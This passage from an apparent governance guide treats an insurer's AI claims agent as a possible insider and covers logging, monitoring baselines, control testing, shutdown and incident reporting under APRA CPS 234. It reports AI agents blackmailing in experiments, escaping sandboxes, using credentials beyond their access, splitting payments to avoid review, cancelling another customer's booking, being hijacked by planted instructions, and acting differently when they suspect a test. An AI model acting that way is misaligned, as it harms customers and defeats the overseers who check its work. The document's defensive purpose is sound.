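The insurer's customer website is more exposed, because an agent with a customer's password could change her bank details just before a claim is paid. As well as sending such claims to an officer, the insurer should require a new check before the details are changed, such as a code sent to her phone, and confirm the new account with her through another channel. It could offer agents separate read-only access to the progress of a claim, which is probably what most customers want.

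The insurer also has to tell customers what they are responsible for. APRA counts customers among the parties whose responsibilities a firm's security policies must address. A clause in the terms that forbids sharing passwords would be enough for that purpose, but it won't stop a customer from sharing hers if her agent has no other way to check on a claim.

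## Treating the agent as a possible insider

The insurer's claims agent has wider access than a customer's agent, which can reach only that customer's account. It reads the whole claims mailbox, opens policy records and pays people, and the systems it uses treat all of this as normal business. Firms have long worried about employees in a similar position, and many run an insider-risk programme that vets staff, limits what each person can do, looks for unusual activity and removes access when people leave. The insurer could add its agents to that programme, but the programme's definitions and many of its measures are designed for humans.

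### Who counts as an insider

*Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes an insider as "any person who has or had authorized access to or knowledge of" an organisation's resources. An insider threat is the potential for that person to use the access or knowledge to harm the organisation through malice, complacency or accident. Carnegie Mellon University's CERT division, which has studied insiders for more than two decades, uses a similar definition. In its *Insider Threat or Insider Risk* (2020), the threat comes from "an individual" with present or past access who could use it harmfully, "either maliciously or unintentionally".

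The claims agent isn't a person or an individual, so read literally, both definitions exclude it. It meets the other elements easily.

- **Authorised access.** The insurer gave the agent its four credentials. The words "has or had" would also cover a retired agent whose payments key still works.
- **Knowledge of the firm.** The standing instructions state the A$2,000 threshold and which claims to pass on, and the memory holds notes on earlier claims. The insurer can delete this knowledge, which it can't do with a former employee's. But an attacker who hijacks the agent may be able to make it output its instructions in full.
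- **Ability to do harm.** Without a daily cap, the agent could pay out up to A$36 million in 30 days, and it could also leak medical records.
- **Intent.** Neither definition requires it. One of CISA's examples of an accidental insider is someone who opens a phishing email's infected attachment, which is very close to what happens when the agent reads a planted instruction.

CISA revised its insider threat guide on 9 September 2026, adding material on the use of AI to manipulate or deceive, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) points out that the new material omits the risk from AI agents themselves. The omission is odd because CISA also co-wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, which warns that an attacker can exploit a compromised agent "as an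 insider threat".

Others have proposed wider definitions of an insider. The security company Proofpoint suggests "any human or non-human actor" with trusted access, and Rex Booth, security chief at the identity company SailPoint, told SecureWorld that the category now includes AI agents. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) make the same case to the US government in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*. They found that most official definitions refer to "a person" or "personnel", so existing programmes may not cover AI models. Most of these researchers work for Apollo Research, which tests models for harmful behaviour, and Proofpoint and SailPoint sell security products. All of them could gain from a wider definition, but the gap in the official wording is real.

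A firm can close this gap in its own policy by replacing "person" with "principal". That would be particularly useful in New York, where the duty to monitor authorised users doesn't literally cover agents.

### Whether the word implies a motive

Many people would object to calling software an insider. According to the SANS Institute's *Decoding Insider Threat*, most people take "insider threat" to mean a trusted individual who does harm on purpose. An older CERT definition of a malicious insider covered people who "intentionally exceeded or misused" their access. Calling an agent an insider can therefore suggest that it has a grudge or a plan. Anthropic encouraged that reading in 2025 by describing models that "independently and intentionally choose harmful actions", a passage quoted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026).

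The category of insider depends on access. Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) reviewed the literature and found that most definitions of an insider don't mention malice or exploitation. It is changing its own terms to distinguish everyone with access from the few who become a threat. The IT Law Wiki records a technical definition that already fits agents. It describes an "entity inside the security perimeter" that uses its authorised access in ways the party that granted it has not approved.

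Access is a better test than motive for deciding whom an insider-risk programme should cover. As with an agent, nobody knows a human officer's motive when a bad payment leaves the insurer, and a payment limit works the same way whether she is dishonest or careless.

Motive matters more once an investigation starts. Investigators look for debts or grievances, and managers rely on the threat of dismissal to deter people, but neither approach makes sense for an agent. The word "insider" can also make an incident sound like a betrayal by the agent when in fact someone at the firm gave it too much access. The Australian Signals Directorate wants firms' policies to state who is legally accountable for agents and who owns the risk. The insurer can call the agent an insider because of its access and record the cause of each incident separately.

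### Three explanations for one bad payment

Suppose the insurer discovers that the claims agent paid out A$1,900 when it shouldn't have. There are three possible explanations, and each calls for a different response.

**An outsider hijacked the agent.** A hijacked agent is like an employee who opens an infected attachment. The attack on the coding assistant Cline began this way, and Krebs (2026) reports that it left thousands of systems with an unwanted AI agent that had full access to them. The insurer should remove the planted text and look for other claims from the same attacker.

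**An employee used the agent to exceed her own rights.** In the Directorate's firewall example, an employee asks an agent to install a security patch and delete logs she isn't allowed to touch. She is an insider in the ordinary sense, and the agent is her tool. The deletion could also destroy evidence against her, so the Directorate recommends holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it. At the insurer, a trainee might ask the agent to pay a friend's claim. The insurer would have to deal with the trainee and fix the missing permission check. It shouldn't assume she is guilty, though, because she may not know that a request exceeds her rights if the agent carries it out without objection.

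**An agent can misuse its access with no attacker involved.** The Directorate calls one form of this "specification gaming", in which an agent technically achieves its goal in a way that defeats the purpose. It gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates to avoid restarts. Suppose the insurer's instructions say to settle valid claims on the day they arrive, and one comes in for A$3,600. The agent splits it into two payments of A$1,800. The claimant is owed the money, but the split avoids the officer's review that the claim should have had. A limit on the total paid per claim would prevent this.

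A milder insider risk is that an agent can leak data while working as designed. Proofpoint observes that people often ignore files they are technically able to open, while an agent with a question to answer searches every source it is allowed to use. An agent that helps staff with office questions could quote from a salary spreadsheet that someone left on a shared drive years ago.

### Evidence that agents misuse access unprompted

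#### The 2025 experiments

*Agentic Misalignment*, published by Anthropic in June 2025, tested 16 models from several developers as email agents at invented companies. In the best-known scenario, the agent's goal conflicted with the company's new direction, and it read emails showing that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In another scenario, models leaked confidential documents to a competitor. Telling the models not to do such things reduced the behaviour but didn't eliminate it.

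Critics called the scenarios contrived, and Anthropic largely agreed. The emails put the affair and the replacement side by side and left the model little choice but blackmail or failure. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* includes Anthropic's description of "artificial scenarios" and its statement that it knew of no such case in real use. The results also depended on whether the model took the scenario seriously. Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% where it stated that it was a test. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) objected more generally that research on AI scheming relied too much on anecdotes, often lacked proper controls, and described models in terms of human motives.

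These rates can't predict what a claims agent will do, and the models tested are now old. But the experiments showed that models from several developers could use private information in a mailbox against the person it concerned, without an attacker telling them to. The claims mailbox contains plenty of such information.

#### Tests in 2026

A firm has more reason to worry about an agent that goes beyond its permissions to finish ordinary work. Anthropic tested for this in a sandbox it had deliberately weakened so that a model could get out if it tried. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. The figure was 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

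That is a fall of more than 90% between two versions in the same line, so an insurer that stays on an old version to avoid unexpected changes may be keeping the riskier model. The low rate calls for some caution, because *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic hasn't estimated how suspicion of being tested changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, from April 2026, describes severe incidents with early versions that staff had used extensively and some outside customers had tried. According to Anthropic, those versions searched for credentials and sometimes reached resources the company had deliberately withheld, including credentials for messaging services and source code. Anthropic linked the improvement in later versions to changes in training. These incidents are another reason to use a credential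 broker for any agent that can run commands.

In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions (single model responses) it monitored. The actions seemed aimed at finishing the assigned task, not at an independent goal. Even a rate that low can matter at high volume. If the claims agent needs eight completions per claim, it produces 1,600 a day, and 0.01% of those would be about one unwanted action every six days. Anthropic's figure doesn't come from claims handling, so the insurer's rate could be much higher or lower.

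#### Incidents on real systems

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then checked its own records and reported, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The company later found a fourth case, and a search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In all four cases, the model was told during the test that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it.

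In a test where the UK AI Security Institute had allowed internet access, Mythos 5 went beyond the test's scope and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, as described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

These were all hacking exercises in which the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so they are weak evidence about an agent that settles claims. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers more ordinary situations. Claude got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic reports minimal impact and gives few details, partly to protect the organisations involved. An agent could also use shortened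 links to get around a firm's list of forbidden web addresses.

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic because it searched for such cases and published them. The evidence doesn't show that other developers' models behave better.

#### The gym booking

In August 2026 an Australian identified only as Andrew told ABC News that he had asked an AI agent to book his gym classes. The agent, OpenClaw running Claude Opus 4.6 (Willison, 2026), found a way to book classes much further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. According to Schneier's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026), the agent reported that it had removed another customer from the list while testing whether this was possible.

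The gym's booking system never checked whether a user had the right to cancel someone else's reservation. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* quotes the agent's report that it tried this on the person in first place and that the cancellation "actually went through". The next day, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published advice describing the incident as specification gaming and noting that the agent's user, Andrew, hadn't explicitly approved the removal and that the agent couldn't reverse it.

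The story rests mainly on one user's account, but its ordinary setting makes it a useful example. Andrew asked a question, and the agent responded by carrying out the action. A claims officer could easily get the same result by typing "Can this claim go through today?" The insurer needs to keep her exact words, because whether it blames her or the agent for the payment depends on them. A permission check in the gym's system would have prevented the removal however the agent interpreted the question.

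### Applying an insider-risk programme

Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) reports that CISA recommends having a group from physical security, human resources, IT, legal and privacy teams run the programme. For agents, the insurer should add their business owners and the person who manages the relationship with the model provider. Human resources should stay in the group because an employee may be behind an incident. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, says that security staff mostly aren't thinking about AI and AI experts mostly aren't thinking about insider risk.

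#### Vetting

Employers check applicants' identity, references and criminal record. For an agent, the useful equivalent of a reference is a trial in the job it will do. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing models under hostile conditions that match their actual use. The insurer can also run the agent on 1,000 old claims and compare every decision with the one officers made, which it could never do with an applicant.

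Even if the agent misuses its access in none of 1,000 independent test claims, the true rate could be about 0.3%, using the usual 95% confidence level. At 200 claims a day, that would be three incidents in a working week. The trial also covers only one combination of model, instructions and tools. Unlike a vetted employee, the agent can effectively be replaced by a model update, so the insurer has to repeat the vetting after each update.

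#### Role limits

Limits on access and separation of duties apply to agents almost unchanged, because systems enforce them regardless of who makes the request. Compulsory leave is also worth adapting. Many banks make staff in sensitive jobs take two uninterrupted weeks off, because colleagues who take over their work sometimes discover fraud.

The insurer could switch off the claims agent for one week a year and have officers handle its claims. If they reject noticeably more repair quotes than the agent usually does, the insurer should find out why. The week would also give officers practice for an outage. Mandatory leave is less effective for agents than for people, because a dishonest employee often has to keep hiding her fraud, while a hijacked agent's fraud may sit in a closed claim that nobody has reason to reopen.

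#### Reporting channels

Colleagues often notice that something is wrong before any system detects it. Officers and claimants both need a simple way to report odd behaviour by the agent. A claimant who calls to ask why she received two payments may be the first to reveal a fault.

A firm can give the agent a reporting channel too. Francesca Gomez tested this in *Adapting Insider Risk mitigations for Agentic Misalignment* (2025), using Anthropic's blackmail scenario. She drew on research into how stress, and an employer's poor response to it, can push an employee towards harm. She let the models escalate concerns to someone outside the dispute, with a guaranteed pause and an independent review. Across ten models and 66,600 runs, the average blackmail rate fell from 38.73% without any safeguard to 1.21% with the channel. Adding emails that reminded everyone of the company's rules lowered it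 to 0.85%.

This is a large effect for a measure that takes little work, although the study uses the same contrived scenario. Part of the benefit may come from giving the model a third option. That is still useful at the insurer, where an agent that can't complete a claim within its limits needs an alternative to looking for a way around them. The insurer's software should let the agent refer the claim to an officer with a reason, and the insurer shouldn't count these referrals as failures when measuring the agent's performance.

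The agent's reporting channel should stay inside the firm. Pistillo and colleagues list whistleblowing among the ways a model could leak information, and an agent that emailed a journalist about a suspicious claim could expose an innocent customer's medical history. The insurer also can't rely on the channel during an attack, since a hijacked agent is unlikely to report itself.

The technical standards under DORA require staff to know the channels for reporting anomalous behaviour, but they don't ask firms to give software one.

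#### Deterrence and trust

Threats of dismissal or prosecution have no useful equivalent for an agent, and annual security training doesn't carry over either. A firm can put the rules from that training in the agent's standing instructions, but the agent may not follow them.

The Australian Signals Directorate suggests giving agents trust scores and lowering them after unusual behaviour. Lowering a score makes sense if it automatically reduces what the agent may do. A high score should carry much less weight than an employee's good record, because an agent that has handled ten thousand honest claims well could still follow a malicious instruction in the next email.

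This is one reason to doubt the claim by Pistillo and colleagues that AI models have become "functionally indistinguishable" from human personnel as a source of insider risk. The harm can be the same, but an employer has different ways to prevent it, such as deterring a person or testing an agent thousands of times before giving it access.

#### Departures

One practice in the Software Engineering Institute's *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats*, an early CERT guide, is to deactivate computer access after termination. Revoking an agent's credentials when the agent is retired serves the same purpose. The insurer should also keep a copy of the agent's memory and instructions for as long as an investigation might need them, then delete every copy, including any held by suppliers.

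CISA's revised guide emphasizes hostile departures, when a dismissed employee may want revenge. An agent has no such feelings, but the 2025 experiments suggest that the insurer should keep plans to replace it out of any mailbox it reads, and should revoke its credentials before announcing the change.

The bigger risk comes from people who leave while their agents keep running. An engineer who built an agent may know its keys or still be able to send it instructions from a private email address. An ordinary leaving checklist that covers her laptop, badge and login would miss this access, so on her last day the insurer should also list every agent she owns, can edit or can instruct, give each one a new owner, and replace any fixed keys she could have copied.

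### Logging the agent, the person and the instruction

To work out which of the three explanations is right, an investigator needs, in addition to the payments log, a record that connects each action to the agent that took it, the person the agent was working for and the text it was working from.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Action | Payment of A$1,900 on one claim at 10:42, and the payments system's decision |
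| Agent | claims-agent, with the versions of its model, software and instructions |
| Person | claims-officer-417, or "none" for a claim that arrived by email |
| Instruction | The officer's exact words, or the email that started the work |
| Text the model read | A fingerprint of each document and tool result |
| Credential | The token's serial number, but never the token itself |
| Case number | One number shared by every agent that worked on the claim |

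A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from a file's contents. If anyone alters the file, the code no longer matches. The insurer can store each document once and put only its fingerprint in the log.

If an outsider hijacked the agent, the record of its activity should lead to a document containing planted text. If an employee misused it, the record should include the employee's name and request. If investigators find neither, it becomes more likely that the agent misused its access without an attacker directing it, although the planted text may be well hidden.

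The record shows everything the model read, but not which part led to the payment. An investigator who suspects the attachment can rerun the claim in a sandbox with and without it. A model's output is partly random, so one run of each isn't enough. If the agent requests the payment in 18 of 20 runs with the attachment and in none of 20 without it, the attachment is almost certainly the cause.

The case number matters when several agents share the work. The Directorate describes a group of agents that together approve a wrong payment, and fragmented logs make it hard to tell which agent caused the error. Without a case number, the insurer might have the trial agent's summary and the claims agent's payment in separate logs with nothing to connect them.

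The agent's software and the systems it calls should write these records, because a hijacked agent could write a false file note. The Directorate recommends running agents where they can't write to logs, and using independent monitoring to compare agents' reports with system logs. It also recommends flagging any difference between an agent's stated plans and its actions. If the claims agent's note reads "referred to officer" but the payments system shows a payment, someone should review the claim that day.

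Log size shouldn't be a problem for the insurer, although the Directorate warns that comprehensive logs can be very large because agents produce long chains of reasoning and repeat the same context. If the model receives 100 kilobytes of text in each of eight rounds per claim, 200 claims a day produce 160 megabytes, or 40 gigabytes over 250 working days, even without removing the repetition. Privacy is a harder problem because the log will hold the same medical and bank details as the mailbox, so it needs at least the same sensitivity rating.

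The DORA standards require firms to protect logs from tampering and to synchronise their systems' clocks, which makes it possible to order events from different logs. New York's Part 500 requires firms to keep for five years the records needed to reconstruct material financial transactions, and for three years the audit trails used to detect security events. Neither specifically requires firms to keep the text a model read. A firm could therefore comply with both and still be unable to explain why its agent made a payment.

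### Why baselines built on people misfire

Many firms look for insiders with tools that learn what each user normally does and raise an alert when that changes. These tools often learn from employees' activity. Suppose the insurer's claims officers each handle about 25 claims a day, and the tool raises an alert at three times that number. The claims agent would trigger it by midday every day. Other alerts would also misfire. For example, a tool may treat logins from Sydney and Melbourne within five minutes as a sign of a stolen password, but two copies of the agent can legitimately run at once, one in each city.

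After a week of false alarms, someone will probably exclude the agent's account from monitoring. The insurer will then get no alerts about an account with a very high sensitivity rating.

The tool can also miss real problems, because a hijacked agent works at its usual speed, from its usual computer, with its usual credentials. Comparing the agent with its peers, which often exposes a dishonest employee, may not help either. If ten copies of the agent run on the same model with the same instructions, a fault will probably affect all ten, so none will stand out.

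The insurer should build a separate baseline around the claim. For a simple claim, the agent normally opens one customer's records, makes at most one payment and emails the address on file. Opening a second customer's policy would be unusual at any hour or speed.

Daily totals are useful for finding larger changes. The agent normally makes about 20 unreviewed payments a day. If claims arrive independently, the daily count will have a standard deviation of about √20, or 4.5. A day with 30 payments is 2.2 standard deviations above normal, which could be chance. Five such days in a row would bring 150 payments where the insurer expected 100, with a standard deviation of 10, and chance would very rarely produce that total. The insurer could discover in this way that a new model has started paying quotes with no business number. A storm would produce the same pattern, so the insurer should compare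 the count with the number of claims received. It also needs a new baseline after each planned update, once someone has checked that the new behaviour is acceptable.

Most alerts will still be false. Suppose five of the insurer's 50,000 claims in a year involve hijackings, and its monitoring flags 1% of honest claims and 80% of hijackings. It would flag about 500 honest claims and four hijackings, so fewer than one alert in 100 would be real. Mika Aalto of the security training company Hoxhunt told SecureWorld that insider threats are "needles in boxes of needles", because the people being monitored are authorised users doing their jobs.

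Two false alerts a day are manageable if each takes little effort to handle. The insurer could send each flagged claim to an officer before paying it, which would take her about 40 minutes a day at 20 minutes a claim. Suspending the agent every time would be far more disruptive, so the insurer should reserve that for stronger signs of misuse, such as an attempt to open records unrelated to the claim.

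Counting payments won't reveal slow theft. One false payment of A$1,850 a day raises the expected number of payments over 30 days from 600 to 630. That number normally varies by about 24, so the extra 30 would hardly stand out. Comparing account numbers before each payment is more likely to expose the false payments.

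## Testing controls, stopping the agent and reporting incidents

A control can look right in a configuration file and still fail. For example, the payments system might enforce the A$2,000 limit on the claims agent's usual connection but not on an older one that nobody has switched off. CPS 234 requires firms to test their controls, plan for incidents and report serious ones to APRA.

### What CPS 234 requires firms to test

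In paragraph 27, APRA requires a "systematic testing program". The type and frequency of tests depend on how fast threats change, how critical and sensitive the asset is, how much harm an incident could do, how exposed the asset is to environments where the firm can't enforce its security policies, and how much and how often the asset changes. Nearly all of these factors are reasons to test the claims agent frequently, because its sensitivity rating is very high, it reads strangers' emails, and its model or instructions may change every month.

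The insurer must also judge any supplier's tests that it relies on, and do the following:

- Report to the board or senior management any weakness it can't fix in a timely manner (paragraph 29).
- Use skilled, functionally independent testers (paragraph 30).
- Review whether its testing is sufficient at least once a year, and whenever there is a material change (paragraph 31).
- Have internal auditors with suitable skills review the design and operation of its controls (paragraphs 32 and 33).

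APRA's practice guide describes independent testers as people with no operational responsibility for the control, which excludes the engineers who built the claims agent. The insurer should be equally careful about using the agent's own model to grade the tests, because text that fooled the agent may fool the grader too.

In its 2019 guide, APRA also expects firms to test controls throughout the year if those controls protect assets exposed to "untrusted" environments, which include the internet and connections to customers. One test a year would therefore not be enough for the claims agent. DORA requires at least yearly tests of systems that support critical or important functions. Part 500 requires at least one penetration test a year, in which testers try to break into the firm's systems.

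### Where annual samples fail

In a late-2025 review, APRA found that firms relied on sample-based, point-in-time assurance, which it considered "ill suited to probabilistic models that learn, adapt and degrade over time". Few firms had continuous checks that would catch such changes promptly. Many internal audit and risk teams lacked the skills and tools to assess AI, especially agents, so their work often lagged behind deployment.

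APRA's description doesn't quite fit the claims agent, whose model stays the same until the provider changes it. But the agent's memory grows, staff edit its instructions, and attackers try new methods, so the findings of a March audit may be largely out of date by June.

Random samples are good at finding common faults. If the agent misread 5% of repair quotes, an auditor who checked 60 random claims would have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Hijackings are much rarer. If five of the year's 50,000 claims involved one, the same sample would have a 0.6% chance of including any. The insurer can keep using samples to measure ordinary mistakes, but it needs automated checks on every claim to look for attacks.

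### What to test, and when to test again

The insurer can test its fixed limits without running the model. In a test environment, a tester uses the agent's credential to request payments that the system should refuse, such as one of A$2,001, one on a closed claim, or one to an account that isn't on file. Ordinary software usually gives the same answer every time, so these tests need little repetition, but timing can still matter. If two payments of A$1,900 on one claim arrive at the same instant, the system may check the claim's total before it has recorded either, and pay both.

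Tests that involve the model need many runs, because its output varies. Before launch, the full set might look like this.

| What to test | How | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | Send forbidden requests directly | The systems refuse all of them |
| Ordinary claims | Compare the agent's decisions on old claims with officers' decisions | Errors stay below a rate set beforehand |
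| Planted instructions | Hide text in quotes, policy notes and tool results, and let testers revise it | The agent takes no forbidden action |
| Alerts | Stage a hijacking without warning the security team | Someone responds within 15 minutes |
| Shutdown | Suspend the agent in the middle of a claim | No system accepts its requests a minute later |
| Fallback | Have officers handle a day's claims | Service stays above the insurer's minimum |

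Of the common testing techniques listed in the practice guide, the closest to testing an agent with planted instructions is a social engineering test, in which testers try to trick staff. APRA also wants firms to define in advance what counts as success and when they will retest. Otherwise a team under pressure to launch may see two failures in 300 runs and then set the pass mark to allow them.

After launch, the scope of a retest should depend on what has changed.

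| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model version or fallback model | Everything that depends on the model |
| New tool or source of data | Planted instructions in whatever the tool returns |
| Edited standing instructions | Ordinary claims and planted instructions |
| New permission or higher limit | Fixed limits, alerts and the estimate of the largest loss |
| Newly published attack | Planted instructions that use it |
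| Incident | The control that failed, and any others built the same way |

Retesting is reasonable even after a small edit to the instructions. 300 automated runs would cost US$72 at US$0.24 each, the top of the range for a Trident run, and that could easily be less than the cost of debating whether the edit was material.

### Auditing a whole claim

An auditor who reviews payments one at a time checks whether each was within its limit and properly approved. An agent can pass every one of these checks and still do something the firm would never allow.

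Suppose a claimant asks why her storm claim is taking so long. The agent opens her policy, then an earlier claim on the same policy, which contains her former husband's medical report. It then emails her a summary that mentions his injury. The agent had permission to read both files and to write to her, but the three steps together disclosed his medical history to someone with no right to it.

To catch this, the auditor has to follow one claim from the first email to the last action, checking where information came from and who received it, whether several payments add up to more than anyone approved, and whether the agent's notes match what it did. The auditor should also look at refused requests. Twelve refused lookups followed by a successful one may mean that the agent found a way around a restriction, but a list of successful actions would show only an ordinary lookup.

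Anthropic's search for past break-ins by its models shows how such an audit can miss an incident. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts (full records of a model's work) in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. Anthropic later explained that it had missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had access, and that this set contained the fourth incident. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan of these flagged 9.2 million for signs such as public internet addresses, and Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts.

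The insurer can copy the two stages on a much smaller scale. If simple rules flagged 2% of its 50,000 claims a year, someone would have to read 1,000 whole claims, or four each working day. The insurer should take the list of claims from the payments and claims systems, because a list taken from the agent's records would leave out any claim the agent failed to record.

### What 300 clean trials show

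Suppose the testers try 300 planted instructions and none of them works. If the agent's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. With a failure rate of 1% and 300 trials, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and it is smaller for higher failure rates. The insurer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit is roughly 3/*n*.

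An attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The insurer would need about 5,840 trials with no successful attack to show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of any success in 100 attempts was at most 5%. The true failure rate could be far below 1%, or even zero, but 300 trials can't establish that.

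The trials also have to be independent. If the testers wrote 30 attacks and ran each ten times, and repeated runs usually ended the same way, they would have closer to 30 independent trials than 300. The upper limit would be nearly 10%.

Repeating the whole test until it comes out clean can also mislead. With a true failure rate of 0.5%, a batch of 300 has a 22% chance of being clean. A team that ran up to five batches would have a 72% chance of getting at least one clean batch to show the board. The insurer should count every batch and restart the count only after it has changed something.

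These figures hold only if real attacks resemble the tested ones. But an attacker looks for cases the testers missed, revises each failed attempt, and reuses whatever works. *BrowseSafe++* found that the success rates of fixed and revised attacks can differ enormously. So the 1% limit applies to this set of attacks and is a poor guide to how often a determined attacker would succeed. The set is still useful for comparing model versions, since a new version that fails against 12 of the same 300 attacks is probably worse.

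To better understand what a determined attacker could do, the insurer could give skilled testers two weeks to revise their attacks and record how long the first success takes. Once an attack works, the testers should continue and measure how much money or data they can take before the limits stop them, because that amount is more useful to the board than a pass rate.

### When the model suspects a test

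A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examines new models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings.

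According to cheema, Anthropic's investigators used tools that read a model's internal state, and in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 audit transcripts they connected awareness of a test to a choice the model made. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. This measure comes closer to showing a change in behaviour than the 96%, which doesn't mean that the model changed its behaviour in those runs. Neither of Anthropic's figures shows whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

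*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but describing what the test measured changed the results substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions.

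In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This fits Hsu and Arnesen's result, despite seeming at first to contradict it, because the line said that the benchmark "measures agent behaviour" and so also hinted at what the test was for. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

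Reading what the model writes won't reliably show whether it suspected a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI's results for the older Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

The insurer should therefore make its test claims as realistic as possible. APRA's guide recommends removing sensitive details from real data before using it in tests, which protects privacy. But naming every claimant "Test Customer" gives the model a strong clue that it is being tested. Realistic invented names and account numbers, used consistently in the email, quote and policy, would protect customers without revealing the test.

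The insurer could also add a few test claims to the live queue each week and have the payments system block each payment after the agent requests it. If the agent fails more often on these than in the laboratory, the insurer should trust the live result. Tests of the fixed limits don't depend on whether the model detects them, because the payments system refuses a payment of A$2,001 either way.

### Stopping the agent

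CPS 234 requires firms to have response plans for incidents that could plausibly occur, and to review and test those plans every year. APRA wants the plans to be detailed enough to leave few decisions to make during an incident. For the claims agent, the steps should come in this order.

1. **Suspend the agent.** The payments, policy and email systems refuse its requests, and its software stops starting new work. Sending the agent a message telling it to stop isn't enough, because a hijacked agent may ignore it. The team should also hold any payments that the agent has requested but the bank hasn't yet sent.
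2. **Revoke its tokens and those it passed on.** The login server stops issuing tokens to the agent and cancels the current ones. It must also cancel any tokens that other agents obtained through the claims agent. Under RFC 8693, revoking a token doesn't automatically revoke others exchanged from it, so the login server needs a record of each chain. Someone replaces any fixed keys.
3. **Preserve the logs and memory.** The team copies the agent's memory, instructions, logs and recent emails before anyone cleans them up, and records a fingerprint of each copy. If the model provider deletes claim texts after 30 days, the insurer should ask it to keep the relevant ones.
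4. **Reverse its actions.** The insurer asks its bank to recall the bad payments, corrects records and warns customers who received false emails. It should add corrections to the file instead of deleting the agent's notes, which are evidence.
5. **Run the fallback process.** Claims officers take over the queue.

Suspension comes first because every other step takes time. A hijacked agent making 25 payments an hour could reach its daily cap of A$50,000 in an hour. If the alarm is false, suspending the agent for an hour gives officers about eight hours of extra work, at 20 minutes for each of 25 claims. The security officer on duty should therefore be able to suspend the agent without approval.

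A firm should preserve evidence before reversing the agent's actions, because corrections change the records that investigators need. Asking the agent why it made a payment could suggest where to look, but the answer is only more text from a model that may still be following the attacker's instructions.

The fallback is last on the list, but officers can start it as soon as the agent stops because other people handle the other steps. Stopping the agent could itself create a reporting duty. If the officers can't keep up and claims processing is disrupted for longer than the insurer has said it will tolerate, CPS 230 requires the insurer to notify APRA within 24 hours.

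Managers will want to restart the agent after it has been stopped. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident in which Mythos 5 affected real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes AISI had promised to make before resuming those tests: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring while tests run, and a review of how it designs them. AISI reported the incident in August and resumed most of its testing around the start of October. The insurer could likewise set its conditions for a restart in advance. It should find the cause, remove the planted text from the mailbox and memory, and pass the relevant tests again. The agent could then spend a week proposing payments for officers to make.

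### When misuse of valid access is an incident

A firm would find it hard to argue that an agent's misuse of its own credentials isn't a security incident under CPS 234, even though the agent didn't break in, because the standard's definition of integrity includes freedom from "unauthorised change or usage". How well the definition fits a particular case depends on why the agent acted.

#### A hijacked agent

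If planted text leads the claims agent to pay A$1,850 on a false claim, the payment is an incident. The usage was unauthorised even though the payments system checked the agent's rights and approved the request, because the insurer gave the agent those rights to pay valid claims and gave the attacker none. APRA's own examples of incidents include the compromise of staff credentials through phishing, where the thief's login is also technically valid.

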